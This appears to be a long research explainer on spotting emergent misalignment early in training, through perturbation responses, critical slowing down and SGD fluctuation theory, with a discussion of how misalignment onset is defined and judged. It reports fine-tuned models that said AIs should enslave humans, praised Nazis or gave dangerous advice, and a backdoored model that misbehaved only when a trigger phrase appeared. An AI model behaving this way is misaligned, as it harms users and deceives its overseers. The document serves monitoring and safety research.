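# Detecting emerging unwanted behaviour by tracking how models respond to small distribution shifts

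## Unwanted behaviour that appears during training, and the case for early detection

Language models sometimes learn unwanted behaviour during training. Developers usually look for it by asking the model questions and grading the answers, which works once the behaviour appears in the answers. Some researchers propose also changing the model's inputs or training data by a small, known amount, measuring how much the model changes in response, and repeating the measurement as training continues. If the size of that response shifts before the answers do, developers might have more time to stop or correct the training run. Theory gives some reason to expect such a shift, and researchers have looked for it in small models around changes they already knew about, but few have looked for it ahead of unwanted behaviour.

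### Some machine-learning terms

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Current models have billions of them. At each training step, a program feeds the model a random batch of examples, computes the loss (a single number measuring how badly the model predicted them) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training.

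The loss landscape is a map of all possible weight settings in which height represents the loss, and training moves a model downhill on it. The low ground is rarely a single pit, because many changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged, a property called degeneracy. Two models can therefore reach the same loss by different internal means, as the 2025 talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* pointed out. Even two models that behave identically on the training data can behave differently once people start using them.

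They diverge because of distribution shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use, or their proportions, differ from those in training. Most such shifts are unplanned, but early detection relies on small ones that developers make on purpose, such as slightly increasing the share of legal text in the training data or lightly rewording the test questions.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, narrower set of examples. Much of it uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + sBA, where B and A are two thin matrices that training adjusts and s is a fixed scale. In the smallest version, rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. A 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries, while its rank-1 adapter has 10,240. Activations are the intermediate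 numbers a model computes between input and output, and they differ from one input to the next even when the weights don't change.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task had caused unwanted behaviour well outside that task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model about things unrelated to code. Evans gave examples of its answers in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk on the work. When asked for three thoughts about humans and AIs, the model could reply that AIs are superior and should enslave humans. Other answers contained dangerous advice or admiration for Nazis. The team called this emergent misalignment, as researchers in the field call an AI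 "misaligned" when it acts against human intentions or values.

A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no such answers, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for a stated reason, such as a security course, gave almost none. The implied intent therefore seems to have made the difference. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training. Evans's tentative explanation is that a generally malicious assistant is more likely to write sabotaged code, so each training step makes the assistant a little more malicious, and nothing in the data counteracts this.

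The rate of misaligned answers depends on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original paper's main rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The 6% figure is fairer because the original team picked the eight questions afterwards for showing interesting behaviour. In both cases, a second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence, which excluded gibberish.

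The effect has been reproduced, but not consistently across models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested twelve open models, each with two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, Nadaf found that insecure code produced 1.8 to 5.2% misaligned answers and the educational version 4.5 to 8.0%, the reverse of the expected order.

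Studying the process step by step therefore requires a small model with a stronger effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues built such models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports instead of code. According to the summary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion weights, and a 14-billion-weight model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while 99% of its answers stayed coherent. A rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to produce misalignment.

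That last finding makes the learning easy to track, because everything the model has learned lies in two vectors. Turner's team measured how sharply the adapter turned during training, using a calculation described in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The measure is the cosine of the angle between v(t−5) − v(t) and v(t+5) − v(t), where v(t) is the adapter vector at training step t. It is −1 when the vector moves in a straight line and +1 when it doubles back. Turner's team saw the adapter turn sharply within a narrow window of steps. They interpreted this as the point where it learned the misaligned direction, and reported a correspondingly sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour.

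Rao and colleagues could not confirm the link between the spike and emergent misalignment, even though the spike is the best-known internal marker of its onset. When they trained a model of the same size on the financial advice, they saw a spike near step 200, but it did not track the rate of misaligned answers. Later phases of training also produced peaks and troughs, whether the model was getting better or worse. The comparison is imperfect because the misalignment rates they cite come from a run with a larger adapter.

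Researchers also disagree about when misalignment emerges. Schreiber and Goldstein compared each checkpoint of the insecure-code model with its secure-code counterpart and looked for the last one without a statistically significant loss of alignment. In one DeepSeek run that was step 8 of 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the coding task; 93% was also the average across the affected runs. This suggests that misalignment emerges late in learning the task. Evans instead described a gradual rise, with a gap between the insecure-code and secure-code models very early in training. The difference in measurement probably explains part of the disagreement. Evans plotted the probability the model gives to misaligned answers, which can rise for some time before it makes a significant difference to a few hundred graded samples.

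### What one can measure at a checkpoint

Someone who has a checkpoint can measure four things about it: its outputs, its internal state, its response to a perturbation, and its spontaneous fluctuations.

Outputs are what matter in the end, but testing them is an imprecise way to detect misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tests each checkpoint with 72 questions, sampling one answer to each, and counts a checkpoint as dangerous when more than 6% of the answers are misaligned. That means at least five answers if the judge excludes none. A single misaligned answer gives a rate of 1.4%, roughly the level the paper treats as noise, and a model that misbehaves one time in a hundred has about an even chance of giving no misaligned answers at all. More samples would reduce this problem, but the rate would still depend on the choice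 of judge, threshold and prompts. A low overall rate can also hide changes in specific behaviours, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with low rates can have shifted substantially on individual behaviours. More samples would also miss a case from Betley's original experiments, in which the model wrote insecure code only after a trigger phrase and gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present.

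The internal state means the model's activations, or summaries of them. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many separate features, and found a feature that is active on the speech of morally dubious characters. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature's activation rose with only 5% bad data, when the output test still found 0% misaligned answers. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The comparison is between models trained separately on different data, not between points in one training run, so although the result is suggestive and often taken as early warning, it doesn't measure lead time in training steps. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations from before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned the model's answers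 to particular questions would be afterwards.

Measuring a response requires an intervention. If Q is the quantity of interest and h is the size of the perturbation, the response is (Q(h) − Q(0)) / h, the change in Q per unit of perturbation. A susceptibility is a version of this for vanishingly small shifts in the data, averaged over nearby weight settings. One direct way to measure a response is the forked run, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes as starting several continuations from one checkpoint, varying a single factor and comparing the resulting models. Such experiments have shown that degraded data can leave permanent deficits if it is introduced early in training, but not if it is introduced later.

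Nadaf's paper applies a response measurement to emergent misalignment itself. Before any training, Nadaf computed the first step of fine-tuning a 14-billion-weight model on insecure code and estimated how far that step would raise a margin, defined as the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned answers, on questions unrelated to code. Across questions, the estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the margin actually moved over as many as 375 steps. However, they mostly predict how easily each question's margin moves under fine-tuning on either the insecure or the educational code. The educational code also raised the margin, and the graded answers did not separate the two datasets in the expected order. The method therefore predicts a shift in probabilities, which is not enough on its own to serve as an alarm for misbehaviour.

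Any quantity measured during training fluctuates even without intervention, because each step uses a random batch. One can record how widely it fluctuates and how long each deviation lasts.

A ball resting in a valley illustrates why a model's responses and fluctuations might change before its outputs do. If the valley slowly flattens in one direction, the ball stays at the bottom, and an observer who records only its position sees no change. But a push of fixed strength now moves the ball further, and random jostling carries it further from the bottom, to which it returns more slowly (an effect called critical slowing down). If a model approaches a change in behaviour in this way, its average answers can stay the same while its sensitivity grows.

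The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the loss flattens before unwanted behaviour appears. A model could drift steadily towards bad behaviour, or new data could push it into a different valley of the loss landscape, and neither requires any flattening first. For emergent misalignment, the one relevant measurement is not encouraging. Nadaf examined the loss along the weight directions that misaligned fine-tunes had used and found that it curved upwards as it would around an ordinary minimum, about seven times as steeply as along random directions. However, this was measured on the model before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how the curvature changes as misalignment approaches.

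A more modest reason to expect early signs does not depend on valleys. Grading involves sampling an answer and applying a cut-off, so a model can change a good deal before any answer crosses that cut-off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later begins to solve new ones. Its score on new examples stays low and then jumps, although the internal mechanism behind the jump has been growing gradually. Measuring how log-probabilities respond to a perturbation could detect this kind of change, but so could tracking log-probabilities without a perturbation, which is an obvious alternative method.

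### Where the question came from

The proposal to look for sensitivity during training goes back at least to *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a 2023 research agenda that grew out of a meeting between alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with degenerate loss landscapes. Their working hypothesis was that much of a network's internal structure forms in phase transitions, which are qualitative changes over a short stretch of training. Some phase transitions in physics can be detected because measurable quantities diverge as the system reaches them. One of the agenda's central questions was therefore "What are the right statistical susceptibilities to measure" in order to detect transitions during training. The practical aim was to tell evaluators when and where to look, and ideally to let developers stop a run before deceptive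 tendencies set in.

According to the proposal, this could fail if only a small fraction of important structures form in transitions, or if transitions happen so constantly that nobody can pick out the ones that matter. Another problem acknowledged in the proposal is conceptual. Physics defines phase transitions for large collections of particles but not for a single particle, which is what a training run resembles.

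Two years later, a government funder took up the question. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks which large-scale variables distinguish different kinds of training outcome, and whether developers can monitor them efficiently enough during training to intervene early. The institute knew of no prior work on whether a theory could predict if a perturbed run will recover or diverge, or on whether monitoring after pre-training (the long first stage on general text) could give early warning of phase changes. The agenda is part of a funding programme launched in July 2025. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications and brought the total funding to £27 million; one of the grants went to a Stanford project on making training outcomes more predictable. UK AISI's *The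 Alignment Project*, the programme's home page, lists applications as closed and a similar round in 2026 as unlikely.

The institute's question about early warning is still largely open. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* judged nearly all the evidence that internal changes lead to changes in behaviour to be retrospective, because researchers study the finished model, work out which mechanism matters, and then search the saved checkpoints for when it began to form.

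## Why a model might respond more strongly before it changes

The argument about a ball in a flattening valley can be made exact for a model with a single weight. The algebra makes each assumption explicit, so we can check which ones hold for a neural network.

### One weight in a well

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its loss is F(w) = kw²/2, a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0. The larger the curvature k, the steeper and narrower the parabola. Training moves w downhill at a speed equal to the slope, kw.

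A slight change in the training data adds a small slope to the loss, roughly like a small push h that changes the loss from kw²/2 to kw²/2 − hw. The minimum moves from w = 0 to w = h/k, where the new slope, kw − h, is zero. The response, which is the shift per unit of push, is therefore 1/k. When the push ends, the weight returns towards zero as e^(−kt), which takes a time of order 1/k.

Training also jostles the weight at random. If the noise has strength T, which physicists call the temperature, the weight wanders around the bottom of the well and its variance settles at T/k. The lag-1 autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between readings one unit of time apart, is e^(−k). It is close to 0 if deviations die out quickly and close to 1 if they persist. For h = 0.05 and T = 0.01, the numbers are:

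| Curvature k | Shift of the minimum, h/k | Recovery time, 1/k | Variance, T/k | Lag-1 autocorrelation, e^(−k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Without a push, the average position is zero in every row, but the response, recovery time and variance all grow tenfold from the first row to the last.

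As the signal grows, it also becomes harder to measure, because successive readings become more correlated. At k = 1, a thousand successive readings estimate the variance about as precisely as 760 independent ones would. At k = 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 100.

The example takes the flattening for granted, since nothing in it makes k fall.

### Inferring the response from the fluctuations

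In every row of the table, the variance divided by T equals the response, 1/k. This is a simple case of the fluctuation-dissipation relation, which links how much a system fluctuates on its own to how far it moves when pushed.

The relation follows from assuming that, at equilibrium, the probability of finding the weight at w is proportional to e^(−F(w)/T). Low-loss positions are therefore more likely, especially at low temperature. A push h changes the expression to e^(−(F(w) − hw)/T). Differentiating the average of w with respect to h, at h = 0, gives the variance of w (the average of w² minus the square of the average of w) divided by T. This holds for any loss because the derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the well. For the response of some other quantity, a covariance replaces the variance, and researchers use this to estimate a susceptibility from a single checkpoint.

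In practice, this lets one learn how a system would respond to a push without pushing it. But it requires equilibrium, which is a strong assumption. The distribution of weights must have stopped changing (stationarity), and there must be no net flow of probability between any two states (detailed balance). Steadily stirred coffee is stationary but lacks detailed balance, because its overall appearance stays the same while the liquid keeps circulating.

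### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

Physicists classify phase transitions by how the system's state changes. In a continuous (second-order) transition, the state begins to change gradually at the critical point. In a discontinuous (first-order) transition, the state jumps, as when water boils.

Adding a term to the well, so that F(w) = kw²/2 + w⁴/4, produces a continuous transition. While k is positive, the only minimum is at zero. The bottom of the well becomes flat when k reaches zero, and when k is negative there are two new minima at ±√(−k), or ±0.32 when k = −0.1. The weight moves away from zero gradually, and the warning signs in the table all appear before it starts to move.

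The extra term also makes the response depend on the size of the push. At k = 0.1, a push of 0.05 moves the minimum by only 0.28 instead of 0.50, because the walls steepen further out. A push of fixed size therefore understates the response near a transition, which is why susceptibility is defined using a vanishingly small push.

Some discontinuous transitions give warning and others do not, and a loss with two basins can produce both kinds. A common rule of thumb is that none can give warning, because the system jumps from one basin to another without either having to flatten first. One example of a two-basin loss is F(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2 − gw, which has equally deep basins at w = −1 and w = +1 when g = 0. Suppose the weight starts in the left basin and g slowly rises from a negative value, tilting the loss toward the right basin.

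When g passes zero, the right basin becomes the lower one. A system at full equilibrium would switch there, while the left basin's curvature is still 2, and the rule of thumb holds in that case. But a weight that only moves downhill stays in the left basin until that basin disappears. This happens at g = 2/√27 (about 0.385), when the basin's minimum merges with the ridge beside it in a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The curvature falls to zero as the fold approaches, so the weight slows down and becomes more responsive before it jumps.

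Noise complicates this because it can carry the weight over the ridge early. The table below gives estimated waiting times, still at T = 0.01, from Kramers's formula, the standard approximation for escape over a barrier.

| Tilt g | Curvature of the left basin | Response | Height of the ridge, in units of T | Typical wait before noise carries the weight over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 25 | 300 billion time units |
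| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.2 | 20,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 0.38 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 0.03 | effectively none |

If g rises slowly, the weight will probably jump somewhere between the second and third rows, when its response is 1.5 to 2.5 times its value at g = 0. The large increase in the last row would come too late to warn of the jump. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) describes this as a race against the clock, because the expected wait for a noise-driven jump shrinks as the threshold gets closer and has to stay long enough for someone to compute a signal. In the paper's standard form of the fold, the recovery rate is 2√|λ|, where |λ| is the distance to the threshold, so the system has to come a hundred times closer for recovery to become ten times slower.

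A second exception to the rule comes from network theory. *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks* (Goltsev and Dorogovtsev, 2026) studies the k-core, the largest part of a network in which every node has at least k neighbours (k here is a whole number, not a curvature). Removing nodes at random shrinks the k-core until it suddenly collapses from a finite size to nothing. Although the collapse is discontinuous, a suitably defined susceptibility diverges beforehand, in proportion to 1/√(p − p_c), where p is the fraction of nodes remaining and p_c is its value at the collapse. Physicists call such transitions mixed-order. The warning comes from the clusters of nodes with exactly k neighbours, which fail when they lose a single link, so an observer has to measure how those nodes in particular respond.

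*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) proved that competition between prediction error and model complexity in the loss produces a second-order transition in neural networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in deeper ones. Language models are deep, so they seem to fall in the first-order class, which is less favourable for early warning. But the order alone doesn't determine whether a warning exists, as the fold shows. It also depends on how the training run gets from one state to the other.

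A system can also leave a basin for reasons that have little to do with the basin's curvature. In *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, a review of abrupt change in the Earth system, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three mechanisms. In bifurcation-induced tipping, a slow change in conditions destroys the state the system occupies, as at the fold. In noise-induced tipping, random fluctuations push the system over a barrier. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change so fast that the system cannot keep up with its moving equilibrium. Warning signs based on slowing down depend on small deviations around a settled state, so according to Fang and colleagues they work mainly for the first mechanism and fail for the other two.

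The one-weight well shows how rate-induced tipping works. If the bottom of the well moves sideways at speed v, the weight trails behind it by v/k. When v is large enough, this lag takes the weight past a nearby ridge, even though the curvature k hasn't changed. Fang and colleagues illustrate rate-induced tipping with a simple climate model, which follows its moving equilibrium when a parameter changes at a rate of 0.16 but tips at 0.18.

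Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Beyond Critical Slowing Down*, add two more mechanisms, in which a disturbance displaces the system into another basin or a sudden external shock pushes it there. The shock may be the closest match for emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on insecure code replaces the training data at step zero, so the weights start moving down a new loss landscape, rather than staying settled while the old one slowly deforms. For critical slowing down to precede misalignment in such a run, the model would first have to settle at a stable point on the new landscape, and that point would then have to become unstable. Slow changes in the data mix during a long training run fit the theory of critical slowing down better.

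### How warning signs fare in lakes and the climate

Ecologists and climate scientists have used these ideas for much longer than machine-learning researchers. Their standard example is a shallow lake, which can be clear with plants growing on its bed or cloudy with algae. The plants hold down the sediment, which keeps the water clear enough for them to grow. As fertiliser washes in, the lake stays clear until the plants can no longer keep it that way, and then it turns cloudy. Reducing the nutrients to just below the level at which the lake turned cloudy doesn't make it clear again. In the models, the switch happens at a fold, and the lake should recover more slowly from disturbances as it gets closer to that fold.

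*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes a test of this kind of prediction on a whole lake. Ecologists gradually added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web, and monitored an adjacent lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web finished changing, but after it had started to reorganise. The comparison with the second lake is strong evidence that the signals came from the intervention rather than the weather.

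The climate evidence is more indirect. Autocorrelation rose before each of eight abrupt shifts in the Earth's past, including the one 34 million years ago that left Antarctica covered in ice. But researchers chose these records knowing that a shift had followed, so we can't tell from them how often autocorrelation rises without a shift. Fang and colleagues also describe variance and autocorrelation both rising in North Atlantic temperature and salinity between 1900 and 2020. This increase may mean that the Atlantic's overturning circulation is becoming less stable, but the timing of any collapse is uncertain.

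More recent theory has concentrated on how the signals can fail even when a system is approaching a fold. One reason is that observers may be measuring the wrong quantity. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen consider a system that loses stability in one direction, X, while its fluctuations in another direction, Y, stay the same. The observer measures a mixture of the two, at an angle θ to X. The variance of this mixture still diverges at the fold unless θ is exactly 90 degrees, but far from the fold most of it can come from Y. In the one-weight example, suppose the measured quantity also includes unrelated fluctuations with a variance of 1. When k falls from 1 to 0.1, the underlying variance grows tenfold, but the total variance rises by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.10. An observer who ignores the mixture will think the threshold is further away than it is.

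The response to a deliberate perturbation also depends on the perturbation's direction. Chekroun and Lucarini studied a climate model that tracks temperature at 37 latitudes and can tip from a warm state to a frozen one. Near the tipping point, some patterns of deviation take much longer to fade. These slow patterns affect the measured response only if the perturbation excites them and the measurement is sensitive to them.

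This is a serious restriction in a model with many weights. Even the smallest adapter from the emergent misalignment experiments has 10,240, and in that many dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.01 with any given direction. A softening direction contributes 1/k to the measured response, multiplied by its cosine with the push and its cosine with the measurement. If the push and the measurement are both random, a response that grows from 1 to 10 along the softening direction adds only about 0.001 to the total. A random perturbation will therefore miss almost any specific change, so researchers need some idea of what they are looking for before they choose the push and the measurement.

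A deliberate push has one advantage over measuring variance. Unrelated fluctuations add to the variance however much data is collected. They average out when pushed runs are compared with unpushed ones, so enough repetitions will reveal the response to the push.

Inertia and the type of noise can also distort the signals. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examined a system with inertia, in which the noise acts on the velocity. Near the fold, the variance of its position diverges, but the variance of its velocity stays constant and the velocity's autocorrelation never approaches 1. Many training algorithms use momentum, which carries part of each update into the next and gives the weights something like inertia. If the analogy holds, the size of the updates could look steady while the weights wandered more widely. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also found that when the noise is correlated in time (red noise),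 the variance rises faster but takes longer to estimate, so the warning may be harder to detect than with uncorrelated noise. They conclude that the absence of a signal doesn't show that a system is far from a transition.

### What carries over to gradient descent

Most of this theory assumes that a system has settled and stays that way while conditions change slowly, which is rarely true of models in training. The random batches used in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, also produce noise that differs in several ways from the constant noise in the one-weight example.

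The clearest difference is that developers change the temperature during training. *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* (Yaida, 2018) derives relations for SGD that require only stationarity, not full equilibrium. For a single weight in a parabolic well, one of them reduces to k × variance = ηs²/2, where η is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step) and s² is the mean squared gradient over random batches. At thermal equilibrium the variance would be T/k, so ηs²/2 corresponds to the temperature T.

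Developers typically raise the learning rate at the start of training and lower it later, which can hide a real warning or create a false one. If the learning rate and the curvature both halve while s² stays the same, the variance doesn't change, so a real warning is lost. The autocorrelation from one step to the next is 1 − ηk, so for k = 1, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it from 0.90 to 0.95. This is a false warning, because the landscape hasn't changed.

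The response to a steady push has neither problem, since the tilted minimum is at h/k whatever the learning rate. But the weight takes about 1/(ηk) steps to get there, which is 100 steps when both η and k are 0.1. One of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek runs lasted only 40 steps. In a run that short, a slow direction would not have time to settle, so one would measure an incomplete response.

It is doubtful that training reaches a stationary state. Yaida points out that the weights can keep growing indefinitely under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, when there is no penalty on large weights. Even when training plateaus, the state it reaches can depend on the run's history. If the two sides of Yaida's relation disagree, the run has not settled, but agreement doesn't prove that it has.

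Detailed balance is a worse fit. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD can violate it and leave persistent probability currents in weight space even after the loss has levelled off. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026) describes AI training algorithms in general as far-from-equilibrium processes. If that is right, we can't assume that dividing the variance seen during training by a temperature gives the response. Direct perturbation avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the fluctuation-dissipation relation. Another option is to sample weights around a saved checkpoint using an artificial process with a known equilibrium. The relation then applies to the artificial process, but not to the training run.

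The equilibrium formula is sometimes approximately correct. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) analysed networks that only multiply matrices, which makes exact results possible. When the training labels contain noise, the final distribution along each learned pattern approximately follows the equilibrium form. Without label noise, the fluctuations along a learned pattern die out completely, so their variance is zero whatever the curvature.

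The noise in SGD also depends on the landscape. Kühn and Rosenow (2023), in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*, review evidence that the variance of the noise near a minimum is roughly proportional to the curvature. In the one-weight example, T would then shrink along with k, and the weight's variance, T/k, would stay constant as the well flattened.

In the flattest directions, fluctuations may even shrink as the curvature falls, the opposite of what the equilibrium theory predicts. SGD usually goes through the whole dataset once per epoch, so if one batch pulls the weights one way, later batches in the same epoch are slightly more likely to pull them back. Kühn and Rosenow calculate that this cancellation limits slow drifts, so that below a certain curvature the variance becomes proportional to k. The cancellation should matter less in pre-training, where a model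 sees most of its data only once.

Other work found the same reversal but explained it differently. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) summarises measurements in which the variance was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of a valley's width, so doubling the width would cut the variance sixteenfold. In a parabolic well at equilibrium, doubling the width should quadruple the variance. Kühn and Rosenow argue that the method behind an earlier study of this kind introduced significant artefacts. But in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023), Gross, Raulf and Räth mathematically derived an inverse relation between variance and flatness for a two-layer linear network, and traced it to the coupling between the layers.

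All these results compare different directions late in training rather than following one direction as it softens. They still make a change in the size of ordinary training fluctuations an ambiguous sign. This also matters for spectral heat capacity, a warning signal that researchers compute from how the losses on different examples fluctuate together.

### Leaving a plateau without losing stability

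Some sudden changes in training happen without any flattening. In the deep linear networks that Corlouer and colleagues studied, the loss stays on a plateau, drops, and settles on another plateau as the network learns one pattern after another. On each plateau the weights are close to a saddle, a point where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In a two-layer network without noise, the strength w of one pattern follows dw/dt = 2(s − w)w, where s is its strength in the data. While w is small, it grows exponentially at the fixed rate 2s. If s = 1 and w starts at 0.001, the network has learned half the pattern by time 3.5. If s = 0.5, this takes until time 6.2 from the same starting point. In both cases the pattern grows from the beginning, without any stable state losing its stability, but takes a while to become visible.

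The response to a perturbation does increase here, but for a different reason. A slight change in the starting value of w grows along with w. At time 2, with s = 1, the pattern's strength, w, has risen 52-fold to 0.052 and its sensitivity to the starting value has risen 49-fold, while the loss has fallen by only 10%. Measuring the response would therefore reveal the coming change well before most of the drop in the loss. But w grows just as fast, so in transitions of this kind, a perturbation gives no earlier warning than measuring w directly, if you know which pattern to look for.

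Corlouer and colleagues also found that the random movement along a pattern peaks while the network is still learning that pattern, then declines. They saw the same behaviour in experiments that relaxed the proof's simplifying assumptions. Like the signals in the lake, this peak comes when the change is already under way but not yet complete.

### Transitions in sample size and in training time

Singular learning theory rigorously describes phase transitions that occur as the amount of data increases, not as training proceeds. The theory is Bayesian and assigns a probability, called the posterior, to every possible setting of the weights after n examples. For each region of weight space, the free energy is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient, a measure of effective complexity. The posterior concentrates where the free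 energy is lowest. With few examples, this can be a simple region despite its higher loss. As n increases, the first term grows faster than the second, and at some point the posterior shifts to a more complex region with a lower loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, compared these transitions with what happens in training. Their network compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its weights tend to form regular polygons, with one corner for each input it represents well. The hexagon has a lower loss than the pentagon (0.0482 against 0.0687) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7). The theory predicts that the posterior will switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When the team sampled the posterior, it switched between 600 and 700.

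They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. Some runs that started from four-cornered arrangements moved to the pentagon, but the team never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon. They suggest that this step might be improbable, or that two regions can be too far apart, or the barrier between them too high, for SGD to cross. They write that there is "no necessary relation" between the two kinds of transition.

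The switch from pentagon to hexagon is also a discontinuous transition in which the lowest basin changes and neither basin has to flatten. A monitor that relied on the posterior over all weight settings would register a transition that never happened in training. Methods that sample only near a checkpoint (from the local posterior) avoid this error, but they are insensitive to a distant basin that training may be about to enter.

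Language models see most of their pre-training data only once, so the number of examples and the number of training steps increase together. Both kinds of transition can therefore be tracked against training steps, but SGD still doesn't sample from the posterior, and the barriers remain.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that every transition in training corresponds to a posterior transition between the same two regions. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they saw and is inconclusive for two. Even if the hypothesis is true in general, the number of examples at which the posterior switches doesn't determine the training step at which SGD will make the corresponding transition, or whether a measurement at an earlier checkpoint would have given any sign of it.

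## Defining the event, the lead time and the probe examples

Whether a measurement gives advance warning of a behaviour depends on when the behaviour began, and researchers can get very different start dates for the same model by changing how they define and measure the behaviour. Before training starts, they need to decide which behaviour counts, who or what will judge the answers, how frequent the behaviour must be to count as having begun, how often to save a checkpoint, and which examples to measure on. If they make any of these choices after seeing the results, they can make almost any signal look early.

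### How hard one looks

Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 0.5% of the time, and a team samples 400 answers at a checkpoint. The chance that all 400 are harmless is 0.995^400, or about 13%. With 72 answers, the number sampled per checkpoint in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the chance is about 70%. The team would need about 600 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one that is misaligned. If all 400 answers are harmless, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.75%.

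The meaning of "before the behaviour appears in outputs" depends on how many outputs are sampled. An internal signal may precede the first misaligned answer among 72 samples but come after the first among 4,000. A fair comparison gives the output test as much computing time as the internal method.

Judges make mistakes, so a single misaligned answer is weak evidence, and teams usually set the onset threshold above zero. Chance can still produce a false onset. Suppose onset means more than 1% misaligned answers, or at least five out of 400. A model with a steady true rate of 0.5% will reach five by chance at about one checkpoint in 20, and in about 40% of runs with ten checkpoints it will do so at least once. The recorded onset is then too early, which makes a real warning look late. Retesting the checkpoint with fresh answers removes most of these false onsets.

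### What the judge and the cut-off contribute

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reused models' existing answers and changed only how a judge model scored them. For a model trained on legal data, 26.87% of answers counted as misaligned if the score had to be below 30, and 42.00% if a score of exactly 30 also counted, so about 15% of the answers scored exactly 30.

A simple remedy is to average all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge model assigns to each, instead of using the most likely score. This average rarely falls exactly on 30, and using it gave 32.71% under both rules.

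But averaging doesn't make different judges agree. When Gupta and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, the misalignment rate for another model rose from 3.72% to 8.02%. That model had been trained on 5,000 harmless conversations expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and the like. With averaged scores, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A model trained on 200 harmless answers with a scatological theme reached 4.52%. Both rates are close to the 6% that the trait-space paper treats as dangerous.

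The training may have produced those answers by weakening the model's safety training, reducing its general ability or changing its persona, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Whatever the cause, an onset threshold needs a baseline from a benign run on similar data. The secure-code counterparts that Schreiber and Goldstein trained provide this baseline.

Comparisons between models change much less than absolute rates do when the scoring changes. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs, from 20 to 40, to 509,453 scored answers. At every cut-off, more than 96% of the comparisons showed a lower misalignment rate after a further round of training.

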